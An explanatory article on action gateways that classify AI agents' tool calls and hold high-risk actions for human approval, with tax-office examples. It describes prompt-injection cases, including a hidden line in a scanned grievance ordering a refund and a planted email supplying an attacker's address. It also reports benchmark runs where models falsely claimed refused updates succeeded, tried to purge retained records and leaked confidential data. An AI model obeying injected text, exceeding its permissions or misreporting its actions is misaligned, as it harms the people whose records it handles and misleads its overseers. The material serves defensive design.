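# Action gateways for AI agents: classifying side effects and setting approval levels for high-risk actions

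## What is an action gateway, and why does it sit outside the model?

An action gateway is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can change. When the agent tries to open a file, pay a refund or close a case, the gateway first receives the request, then allows it, holds it until a person approves it, or refuses it. Gateways are well suited to tax offices, benefits agencies, banks and customer service departments, because agents there work with records that determine what people owe and can claim.

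### Agents, tools and official state

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. The model itself produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments, such as "issue refund" with a taxpayer number and an amount. An ordinary program around the model, called the runtime, reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next step. An action gateway sits between the written request and its execution.

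Some of an agent's tools only fetch information, while others can change a system of record. This is a database that an organisation treats as authoritative, such as a taxpayer ledger or a claims file. Some of its entries are housekeeping, but others are official state, meaning they settle someone's money, duties, rights or status. If an agent gives a taxpayer a wrong figure in a chat, the office can correct it in the next message. If the agent posts a wrong penalty to the ledger, the penalty may accrue interest and trigger reminder letters, and it stands until somebody reverses it. A side effect is any lasting change that a tool call makes outside the conversation, such as a ledger entry or an email to a third party.

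An agent's work falls into three kinds, according to how close it comes to making such changes. The agent explains when it gives information, such as an account balance or the deadline for an appeal. It prepares when it drafts a change that has no effect yet, such as a completed refund form waiting in a queue. It commits when it makes the change. Much office clerical work is preparation, so a gateway can be strict about committing without making the agent useless. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computing clusters, recommends a "propose" version of every tool that acts. The agent files its proposal as a change to a version-controlled file, and a separate program applies it, which leaves a history and a way to roll back.

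### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a taxpayer writes that she paid the same bill twice and asks for a refund. The agent calls a tool to look up her account. The gateway checks that this agent may read this account for this purpose, and allows the call. The ledger shows two identical payments, so the agent calls another tool to draft a refund. The gateway allows this too, because a draft moves no money. Then the agent calls the payment tool. The office's rules require an officer's approval, so the gateway holds the call, saves the state of the task and shows an officer the draft and the ledger entries. If the officer approves, the payment runs. If the officer rejects it, the agent receives the rejection as its result and has to tell the taxpayer. If the agent had asked to pay into a bank account that is not on the taxpayer's file, the gateway could have refused the call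 without an officer's review.

This works only if the gateway is the only route to the ledger. An agent that holds its own password to the payment system can bypass the gateway, so the gateway, or a program behind it, has to hold the credentials.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying agents in companies, uses the same three answers but calls them Authorized, Needs Approval and Denied. The system logs every proposal and decision. After a denial, the agent must stop or escalate, and it may not seek the same result through another tool or agent. Developers can automatically test the hold for approval. One test checks that the runtime halts before any side effect, and another checks that it follows the rules after a simulated approval and after a simulated rejection. Ensuring that the action that runs is the one the officer saw requires a separate protocol.

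The gateway needs more than the tool's name to decide on an action. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sends information about the agent, user, tool, arguments and session to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules. The arguments matter because a command that scales up a service can also shut it down if the number is set to zero. The example policy permits read tools within the agent's own area, requires human approval for disruptive actions on live systems, and denies scaling to zero outright.

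An action gateway goes further than ordinary access control, which determines who may open which system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a textbook preprint, gives the example of a manufacturer's purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. The agent follows an instruction on a vendor's catalogue page and places forty bad orders. Access control allows them all because the agent's identity is valid, its role includes the ordering tool, and it acts in business hours. An action gateway might catch them because it checks the order itself, including its value and the origin of the instruction behind it.

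### Why the model's own instructions cannot do the job

A simple alternative to a gateway is to put a rule in the agent's instructions, such as "never issue a refund without approval." Such rules often work, but they can fail because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in a document or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Developers can train models to rank some instructions above others, filter incoming material, or keep powerful tools away from the model that reads untrusted material. Darapaneni and colleagues judge that these measures reduce the problem but do not remove it.

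Their main example is a hypothetical case in an Indian state revenue department, where three agents handle citizens' grievances under a tahsildar, the local revenue officer. An intake agent sorts complaints and summarises the attached documents. A department agent checks the land register and earlier papers on the case, then drafts a reply. An action agent can change a file's status, notify the citizen and, within the rules, refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A complaint arrives with a scanned document containing a line of text that people can't see but the model can read. The text says that the citizen has already won and orders a refund of 5,000 rupees and the closure of the file. The intake agent reports this accurately in its summary. The department agent treats the summary as one more paper on the case, so it prepares to close the file and passes the refund to the action agent, which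 can pay it.

No component has malfunctioned. By the time the sentence reaches the agent that can pay, it looks like a routine request from inside the department, so a warning in that agent's instructions about suspicious documents would have helped little. The amount is also exactly at the limit, so a rule that checked only the tool and the amount would have allowed the payment.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. First, permissions cannot expand when one agent hands work to another, so the receiver's set of permitted actions, A<sub>k+1</sub>, must lie within the sender's, A<sub>k</sub>. Second, an enforcement point in front of every tool checks each action against the calling agent's permissions, regardless of who requested it, and allows it, denies it or sends it for review. It also checks where the instruction came from, and never lets a consequential action run without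 review if the instruction originated in retrieved content. In the revenue case, the department agent asks for the action agent to be given the refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees. The department agent holds neither permission, so the handoff grants only the right to update the file's status. The log records both this reduction and the fact that the instruction came from retrieved content.

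The main advantage of this approach is that it works even if no filter recognises the attack. But it also restricts legitimate actions. In the opening scenario the action agent could pay refunds, whereas in the repaired version no agent below the tahsildar has that right, so even a genuine refund would need the officer's authority. The approach also depends on the runtime, which attaches the label recording where an instruction came from. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that an injection that compromised the runtime could falsify that label.

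They use a simple probability model to estimate how much each part helps. If each handoff has a probability ε of producing a request that exceeds the sender's authority, then with no checks the probability that the final action is out of bounds after k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. At ε = 8 per cent, that is 22.1 per cent after three handoffs and 48.7 per cent after eight. If the narrowing rule catches 95 per cent of the requests that exceed authority, the figure for eight handoffs falls to 3.16 per cent, and if the enforcement point then stops 90 per cent of the remainder, it falls to 0.32 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. The model also assumes that handoffs are independent, which is wrong when one attacker controls what enters the chain, and it leaves out drift, where agents gradually reinterpret the task without exceeding their authority. With similarly assumed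 figures, drift affects 34 per cent of eight-step tasks, and no check on authority reduces it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a formal argument for a check outside the model. The model may only propose actions from a finite list 𝒜, with parameters of fixed types. A function σ, written in ordinary code with no language model, allows or denies each proposal based on the action, its parameters and the context, such as the caller's identity and the scope of the session. A trusted adapter turns allowed proposals into real tool calls. The theorem is that if σ is correct and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside 𝒜 or that σ denies.

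This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it replaces a question about how a model will behave under every possible input with a question about whether a fairly short program is correct. It does not cover the content of the actions that σ allows. Persuasive text does not change how σ evaluates an action, but an attacker may still use it to get the model to fill in parameters that satisfy σ.

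*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tests a check that addresses this gap. In one benchmark case, an agent has made two legitimate refunds and is about to make a third, for $3,612.59, because the customer supposedly never received an earlier refund for the order. The auditing system traces that claim to a digest an attacker had planted, finds that the payment record lists the order as already refunded, and blocks the call. It allows the two earlier refunds, whose values came from the payment record. All three calls use the same operation, so a rule covering all refunds could not have told them apart. This is a single case, so it does not show how often the check succeeds.

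The idea of an outside checkpoint is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on the US Air Force's wish to let people with different security clearances share one computer, on the assumption that some user might be hostile. The report's central concept is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user is permitted to do. It must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A language model falls far short of the last requirement, and prompt injection amounts to tampering, so a model is poorly suited to controlling its own actions. Anderson was mainly concerned with secrecy. In 1987 David Clark of M.I.T. and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst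 & Whinney addressed the greater need of commercial users, which is keeping records correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October, lists the elements of their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Well-formed transactions let staff change the ledger only through controlled programs that keep the books consistent. Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation between people, so that the clerk who prepares a payment cannot also release it. When an agent takes the clerk's place, the same rule separates preparing an action from committing it.

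### The division of work at the IRS

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is applying the same division to its agents, at least as officials and suppliers describe it. In November 2025, Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* reported that the IRS was bringing Agentforce, the software company Salesforce's agent product, into its Office of Chief Counsel, Taxpayer Advocate Services and Office of Appeals. The agents handle case summaries and search, which are both on the explaining side. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive vice president, said that the agents may not make final decisions or disburse funds. Tatum was describing his own company's product, and he attributed the limits to "guardrails", which can mean a sentence in the model's instructions, the absence of any payment tool, or a checkpoint outside the model. Only the last two would still work after a successful injection.

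Two other agents at the IRS were not yet in service in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, which counted them among 61 AI uses at the agency. One examines the code that configures cloud systems, and the other routes scanned mail.

An IRS fraud pilot comes closer to decisions about individual taxpayers. Jim Clifford, who directs return integrity and compliance services at the IRS, described it in November 2026 in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. Machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, and the IRS compares those returns with other data to find the ones with a high risk of fraud or identity theft. The agent would then read what the taxpayer sends in reply, summarise it, build a case and hand it to an employee when it is ready for a decision. Clifford said a person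 will always make the judgements. He gave no date for deployment.

The taxpayer's reply is outside text, like the scanned attachment in the revenue department. If the agent has no tool that changes an account, an instruction hidden in the reply could not trigger a payment, but it could still bias the summary the employee relies on.

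## How does a gateway tell a lookup from a change to official state?

A gateway must classify each call before it runs so that it can let lookups through and hold changes, such as refunds, for approval. Mistaking a change for a lookup lets the change go ahead without approval, which is usually worse than making an officer approve a harmless request. Most designs therefore treat a call as a change unless there is evidence that it only reads.

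A gateway can judge a call's effect from the HTTP method, the verb in the operation's name, a label from the tool's author, the organisation's own registry, or a model that infers the effect. The method, verb and label mostly show whether a call changes anything. It is harder to tell whether the change affects official state, because saving a draft letter and posting a penalty are both changes, and the office's own rules determine which counts as official.

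### The HTTP method

Most business systems receive requests over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and every HTTP request names a method. GET fetches something, POST submits something, PUT and PATCH alter a record, and DELETE removes one. The current standard, RFC 9110, defines some methods as "safe". Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods*, a guide for developers, explains that a safe method is essentially read-only, so the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, as are HEAD and OPTIONS, which fetch information about a resource without its content. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are not safe.

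A request is idempotent if repeating it has the same intended effect as making it once. DELETE is idempotent because deleting a record twice leaves the same result as deleting it once, but it is unsafe because it changes state. Idempotence helps a program decide whether to retry after a network failure, but it does not help a gateway recognise a lookup.

A gateway can apply the method rule without anyone classifying individual tools, and the model's description of a request doesn't affect the result, because the gateway reads the method from the request itself. But a server can ignore the standard's definition of a method. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, from a reference site for web developers, notes that servers may still write logs or statistics when they answer a safe request. That is harmless, but a careless developer can also build an address such as "/cases/4417/close" that closes the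 case whenever someone fetches it. Browsers sometimes fetch links in advance because GET is supposed to be safe, so a browser could close this case before anybody clicked. A gateway that trusts GET would let an agent close it too. An office therefore has to search its own systems for such addresses before relying on the rule.

The opposite mistake, treating a lookup as a change, is more common in ordinary use because many systems accept searches as POST requests. A GET request carries its filters in the address. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) explains that filters there run into length limits and leak into access logs. In a tax office, a GET search by taxpayer number would leave the number in those logs. A POST request avoids this by putting the filters in its body, but a gateway that looks only at the method will count the search as a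 change.

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, approved a cleaner solution. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method that carries a body, as POST does, but is safe and idempotent. It will help only where systems adopt it. Until someone updates its rules, a gateway that recognises only GET and HEAD as reads will hold QUERY requests for approval, which wastes time but does no damage.

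### The verb in the operation's name

Many tools and commands have names that begin with a verb, such as "list payments" or "delete user", and a gateway can sort them by that verb. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, guesses a tool's properties from patterns in its name. It treats a tool as safe to repeat if its name contains "set", "update" or "configure", and it treats a tool named "session.create" as one that does not reach outside its own system.

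Classifying tools by name depends on developers choosing accurate names. The name "get or create case" starts with a reading verb, but the tool creates a new case if it finds none. A tool called "calculate penalty" might only return a figure, or it might also save it to the ledger.

A gateway is safer if it lists the verbs that read data and treats every other verb as a change. An unfamiliar verb then leads at worst to an unnecessary approval, whereas a gateway that lists only writing verbs could let a change through without approval. Tax offices use many verbs that a general list would miss, such as "abate", which means to reduce or cancel a tax or penalty.

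### Labels from the tool's author

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents call external tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the program running the agent, presents them to the model. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools in public repositories, in which tools that modify an external environment grew from 27 to 65 per cent of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

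Since March 2025, developers have been able to label their Model Context Protocol tools. According to a 2026 post on the protocol's blog, four of these labels describe a tool's behaviour, and all are defined as hints in the protocol.

| Hint | What it tells the client | Value if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False |
| destructiveHint | Whether a change can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
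| idempotentHint | Whether the client can safely repeat the call with the same arguments | False |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | True |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without labels can change and destroy data, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside its own system. As a result, a custom query tool without the read-only label will trigger needless "are you sure?" prompts in clients that respect the labels, according to Salesforce's *General Best Practices*. Salesforce says its own tools are labeled accurately, with database queries marked as read-only and deletions as destructive.

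Hints can be wrong because the server's author writes them and may be careless or hostile. A server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files when the agent calls it. When the protocol's developers discussed the hints, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The final specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

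An office can therefore use labels on tools it runs itself to inform its rules, but labels from an outside server cannot justify skipping an approval. The office can still act on an outside label that marks a tool as destructive, because if the label is wrong, the result is at most an unnecessary check.

*Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026) describes MCPProxy, a program that turns the hints into separate permissions for reading, writing and destructive calls. An office could then give an agent only the read permission. This makes the rule enforceable, but a false hint still leads to the wrong permission. Dumbris also notes that most servers leave the hints out.

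*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on reachable servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. Tool developers had set destructiveHint on 65.8 per cent of them, but most of those tools were read-only, and the hint means nothing on a read-only tool. Only 12.9 per cent of all tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1 per cent declared a destructive operation. A single publisher also accounts for a large part of the registry. In a smaller sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counts annotations of any kind on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

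Nobody appears to have published a rate for how often the hints match what the tools do. The census could not measure it because it did not involve calling any tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) addresses a related problem, tools whose descriptions do not match their code. It recommends that developers disclose any changes a tool makes and any data it sends elsewhere, and that clients check descriptions for consistency before offering a tool to the model.

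*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) includes an audit that shows how hard it is to find destructive tools automatically. Two people listed every tool in 40 code repositories and, after settling their disagreements, counted 319 destructive tools among 1,519. An automatic extractor had flagged only 54 of the 319. It had failed to collect 131 and had collected the other 134 without marking them as destructive. Many of the missed tools came from framework wrappers or from tables that generate tools in bulk. The audit did not measure the accuracy of the hints, but an office that scans its code to build a list of risky tools could miss most of them in the same way.

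People also disagree about borderline cases. In a separate sample of 60 tools, the annotators disagreed about whether five were destructive. All five were actions they considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

Five proposals for new labels or closely related features were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one on trust and sensitivity because of gaps they had found when running MCP in production. Another would add a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three would mark unsafe output, secrets and trusted tools. Some of these labels could help a client notice when a session combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, the combination an attacker needs to steal information.

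None of the proposals would make a label trustworthy. The blog post suggests asking whether each one is "a hint or a contract". It argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, the rule belongs in the authorisation layer or the runtime, which can enforce it.

### A gateway that combines the three methods

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the method, the verb and the label together. Era by Eon is a product that simulates a company and its business software. The benchmark uses ten simulated systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets, Slack for messages and Amazon's cloud platform AWS. Agents reach them only through a gateway that passes every read and blocks every write.

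The gateway classifies a request as a read or a write based on how it arrives. For an MCP tool, it relies on the tool's own read-only declaration and treats calls to tools without one as writes. For a direct web request, it treats GET and HEAD as reads and everything else as a write, except for a few POST requests that the real products use for searches. An AWS tool accepts any complete command, so the gateway checks the operation named in the command and treats it as a read if the name begins with a reading verb such as "describe", "list" or "get".

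When an agent attempts a write, the gateway blocks it and records the full content of the attempt. It usually returns an error message that the environment is read-only and nothing has changed. In a few tasks, it imitates the product's success message instead, to test how the model behaves when nothing shows that the write was blocked.

In October 2026, Sadon and colleagues ran 19 models three times on each of 41 ordinary office tasks, such as correcting a patient's allergy record, escalating a ticket or replying to a customer who wanted a refund. They graded each attempted write as if it had succeeded, but do not report how many writes the models attempted. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40 per cent) contained at least one violation.

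Only 13 runs, by five models, broke a stated policy through an action. Almost all were attempts to purge records that the company's retention policy required it to keep. Another 249 runs, by 18 models, sent sensitive data to the wrong audience. For example, twelve models wrote replies telling a customer the confidential score for the risk that the customer would not renew its contract. The gateway blocked these replies because they were writes. In a live customer service department, where agents have to send replies, a rule that separates only reads from writes would either block every reply or let ones like these through.

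The largest group was 290 runs with false claims, often about changes the gateway had refused. In 10 of 57 runs of the allergy task, the model told the clinic that the record was up to date even though the gateway had refused the update. Classifying the update correctly protected the record but did not stop the model from misreporting it. Sadon and colleagues therefore advise organisations to log tool results outside the model and to check the system itself after an agent reports a change.

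The benchmark demonstrates the rules well but is a weak test of their accuracy. The results do not include how often the gateway misclassified a call, and the simulated tools come from the same company that built the gateway, so their labels are more reliable than those of an outside server. The gateway also treats a Slack message and a purge as the same kind of event. That suits a benchmark in which nothing may change, but an office needs agents that can save drafts.

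### Tools that can do almost anything

Some tools have no fixed effect. A database tool may accept any statement in SQL, the standard database language, so the same tool can read one balance or erase the ledger. A shell tool can run any command on a computer, and a browser tool can click any button on a page. A gateway can't classify these tools by name because the name is the same for every use, and an accurate label would have to describe the worst case.

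The gateway can try to classify a call by reading its contents, as the Era gateway does with AWS commands. This works for AWS because each command names one operation, but it is less reliable for SQL. A statement beginning with SELECT normally only reads data, but in some databases it can call a stored function that writes. A shell command can start a script whose contents never pass through the gateway, and a button marked "Next" on a web page may submit a form.

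The best remedy is to split the general tool into narrow ones. The office replaces the agent's tool for running any SQL statement with one that fetches a balance, another that lists payments and a third that drafts a refund. Each has a single effect and a short list of arguments, much like the controlled programs that Clark and Wilson proposed for changes to business records.

Salesforce advises against making a separate tool for every internal API, because the agent will not know what order to call them in. It also advises against a single tool that creates a sales lead, scores it and assigns it to a salesperson, because the agent cannot intervene between the steps. If the right size is unclear, it recommends starting with slightly larger tools and splitting them later.

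A gateway adds another reason to split combined tools. It can only allow or hold a whole call, so it has to treat a combined tool according to its most serious step. Fetching an account and its recent payments in one call is fine because both steps are lookups. But if one tool both drafts and sends a notice, the agent can't draft without approval.

Where staff need flexible queries, the office can give the database tool a read-only login. The database then rejects any change, however the agent phrases the statement, and the gateway does not have to interpret SQL. The restriction has to apply to the agent's own login. Salesforce's hosted MCP server, for example, runs each call with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. If that user is an officer who can alter accounts, the agent can attempt the same changes unless something else stops it.

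A read-only login does not limit where the data goes after it is read. The Model Context Protocol blog warns that one injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak private data, and recommends network controls or an isolated environment for firm guarantees.

If the office can neither split a tool nor restrict its login, it should treat every call as a write. An officer then has to approve each call and understand SQL or shell commands well enough to judge it. That is tolerable for an occasional repair job but not for daily casework.

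### The organisation's own registry

A gateway needs an action registry to determine whether a change affects official state. The registry is the organisation's own list of permitted actions, with the effect, reversibility and approval level of each. It can record that adding a note to a file leaves official state unchanged while adding a penalty creates a debt, even though both add one row to a database.

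Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) explain in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a software supplier cannot write this list for its customers, because the customer chooses the agent's tools and the model chooses which to call and with what arguments. In the system their company, Aurite AI, is building, each customer therefore writes its own catalogue of actions, and the gateway checks every call against it.

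Their gateway refuses any action that the catalogue does not define, and it records the attempt so that staff can decide whether to add the action. If an office installs a tool that merges duplicate taxpayer accounts but forgets to register it, the agent's first attempt to use the tool fails and appears on a list. A responsible officer can then define the action, set its approval level, and let later attempts go through the normal checks.

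An agent may retry a refused action many times, so the system keeps one row for each type of action instead of one for each attempt. This prevents an agent in a loop from filling the table. The system stores the names of the arguments, such as "taxpayer number", but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. If the recording fails, the action is still refused.

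Refusal is the best default for an unknown action. The Era gateway and the MCP defaults are slightly less strict, since they treat an unlabelled tool as a write, which a live system could send to an officer for approval. But an officer has little basis for approving an action whose effect nobody has described, and may not be the right person to approve it. Registering the action first establishes what it does and who should approve it.

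If the gateway stops working, it lets no calls through, so the agents behind it stop too. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this drawback because a gateway that let calls through during a fault would give no protection when something had already gone wrong. They report lessons from building the system and from a small number of private pilots, but no measurements of how well it works.

A registry can also be wrong or out of date. For example, a developer may add a feature that lets a tool update the account, while the registry still lists the tool as a lookup. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that replacing a software component can alter an agent's behaviour while every permission check still passes, and their own gateway does not yet detect this. An office can reduce the risk by reviewing an entry whenever the tool's code changes. It should also keep old versions of each definition so that an auditor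 can see what an action meant on the day it ran.

### Inferring the effect

Writing a registry takes work, so researchers have tried to infer what a request or call will do. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads the user's latest message and chooses one of three routes. "JustAnswer" means the agent can reply without tools, "ReadOnly" means it needs only lookups, and "Mutating" means the request involves a change. Only "Mutating" requests go to the safety check.

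This saves effort, but it classifies the request, and the agent may later make calls the request did not mention. A taxpayer might ask what she owes and attach a document with a hidden instruction to pay a refund. Her question belongs on the read-only route, which skips the check, but the agent might then attempt a payment. The route is safe only if its agent has no tools that write.

Kang and colleagues did not use this router in their experiments, so it has no measured error rate. The version they tested identifies read-only tools from the tools' own metadata and checks every other call for reversibility using an ontology, a formal list of concepts and relations that a program can reason about. A human curator records how each tool's effect can be undone, and the program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed call.

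Each undo step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in the entry. A tool that undoes its own effect under some condition also scores w, provided that the condition holds. A step that only compensates scores w(1 − w<sub>loss</sub>), where w<sub>loss</sub> reflects what is lost, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or sends something outside the system, scores 0. The whole sequence π scores as low as its weakest step:

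φ(π) = min<sub>u ∈ π</sub> φ(u)

For example, a compensating step with w = 0.95 and w<sub>loss</sub> = 0.1 scores 0.855. POLAR refuses calls that score below 0.80 or have no complete undo sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results for the shop were often worse. The score of one of the stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often blocked the return of a delivered order, which customers have good reason to request.

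It is unknown how often POLAR was right to block, because nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. A reduced version that refused nearly every change improved one model's airline score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The gains may therefore come mostly from blocking a weak model's changes in general, rather than from the ontology. Offices need to take some irreversible actions, such as sending letters, so reversibility should help set the approval level but should not by itself determine whether an action may run.

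*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that different tools can do the same thing. A rule written for a tool called "send email" does not cover another called "dispatch message". SecureGARD translates each tool call into a description of the general type of action, its effects, the roles of its arguments, and the context, including where the arguments came from. The rules apply to the type of action, so one rule can cover every tool that sends messages.

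The ontology also records which facts an action requires and which it establishes, invalidates or reveals. If a required fact is missing, the action waits while the agent looks for evidence. If the action exceeds what the user authorised, SecureGARD forbids it. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and a planted email gives the attacker's address and claims that the address is verified. SecureGARD does not accept the email as proof, so the call waits. A contact list lookup then returns a different address for Dora, and SecureGARD blocks the call.

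No planted instruction achieved its goal on the three benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues used, with either of the two main models. We can't tell from this how accurately SecureGARD translates calls into actions, because they give no error rate for that step. Their breakdown of 477 attacked runs suggests that much of the protection came before it. In 421 of the runs, SecureGARD altered the outside material before the agent read it. The agent still proposed an action that served the attack in 38 runs. The rules rejected or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and one went ahead in 26, with some runs in both groups. None of the actions that went ahead completed the attack.

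The translation seems to help the agent finish legitimate work. When Xiong and colleagues removed it, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 34.1 percentage points on one benchmark. But the whole system can be restrictive. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing tools, an agent using GPT-4o-mini and facing no attack completed 46.7 per cent of tasks unprotected and 20.0 per cent under SecureGARD.

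Neither system gives an office good reason to let a model decide at runtime whether a payment is a lookup. Models are more useful for preparing the registry. In POLAR's design, a model reads a tool's documentation and drafts an entry, which has no effect on decisions until a human curator accepts it. An office could prepare its registry faster this way, provided the curator checks each draft against the tool itself, because the documentation may be wrong.

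### Eight tools in a revenue office

The table uses a hypothetical revenue office to show how the methods differ. The second and third columns give the HTTP method and MCP labels that a careful developer might choose. The last two give the entries the office would put in its registry, which distinguish between explaining, preparing and committing.

| Tool | HTTP method | MCP labels | Effect | Registry entry |
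|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up account | GET, or POST for a search | Read-only | None beyond an access log | Explain: allow |
| Explain balance | GET | Read-only | None in the ledger | Explain: allow |
| Draft letter | POST | Writes, not destructive | Saves a draft that nobody outside has received | Prepare: allow |
| Send notice | POST | Writes, not destructive, open-world | May start a deadline, and the office cannot take it back | Commit: check approval |
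| Change address | PUT or PATCH | Writes, destructive | Redirects later notices | Commit: check approval |
| Issue refund | POST | Writes, not destructive, open-world | Pays out money and changes the balance | Commit: check approval |
| Waive penalty | POST or PATCH | Writes, destructive if it overwrites the penalty | Cancels a debt | Commit: check approval |
| Assess penalty | POST | Writes, not destructive | Creates a debt that may accrue interest | Commit: check approval |

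The HTTP method separates the first two tools from most of the others, but it groups a draft letter with a refund. MCP's labels have a more serious gap because they treat a change as destructive only if it removes or overwrites something, and a new penalty just adds an entry to the ledger. The draft letter and the penalty therefore have the same labels, and a client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would post the penalty without it.

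Honest developers may also label the same tool differently. The documentation of Nuxt, a web development framework, includes a sample update tool with the destructive hint switched off. Under that convention, changing an address would count as non-destructive, even though the new address replaces the old one and the next notice goes there instead.

Some tools need more than one registry entry. "Send notice" might cover both a friendly reminder and a formal demand that starts an appeal period, so the office should register each type of notice separately. If "change address" also accepts new bank details, the office should register the bank change as a separate action, because it could send a refund to someone else. The gateway can then choose the entry by checking the arguments.

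The other methods can still catch mistakes in the registry. If the registry lists a tool as a lookup but the tool sends a DELETE request or lacks a read-only label, the gateway should hold the call until someone has checked the entry. A label that matches the registry is weaker evidence, because the same developer may have supplied both while wrongly believing that the tool only reads.

The table shows only which calls need a check. The approval level determines who should approve a refund of 20 pounds or a penalty of 20,000 pounds. The table allows "explain balance" without review because the tool does not change the ledger, but a taxpayer who relies on a wrong explanation may still miss a payment or an appeal.

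## Can reading or explaining itself be an official act?

An agent can do lasting harm in ordinary work even if it changes no record. A customer may spend money because of a wrong answer, a lookup may open files that the office keeps private, and a letter may start a legal deadline as soon as the office sends it. An office that registers a tool as "explain" lets it run without review on the assumption that such harm won't occur.

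### Relying on a chatbot's answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply, quoted in part in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), invited customers who had already travelled to claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,640.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

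The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the dispute as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate and negligent, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

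Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, for a total of 812.02 dollars with interest and fees.

The case has limited weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never produced. A company with better evidence and a clear warning beside the chat window might do better. Still, Air Canada's liability came entirely from what the chatbot told the customer. The answer changed no booking, so a gateway that checked only changes to records would not have stopped it.

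A tax office's position is different because the law may limit what a taxpayer can recover after bad advice. Section 6404(f) of the US tax code, as printed in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, requires the IRS to cancel a penalty to the extent that it results from wrong written advice that an officer or employee gave in an official capacity. The taxpayer must have made a specific written request for the advice, reasonably relied on it, and supplied adequate and accurate information. The relief covers the penalty but not the tax.

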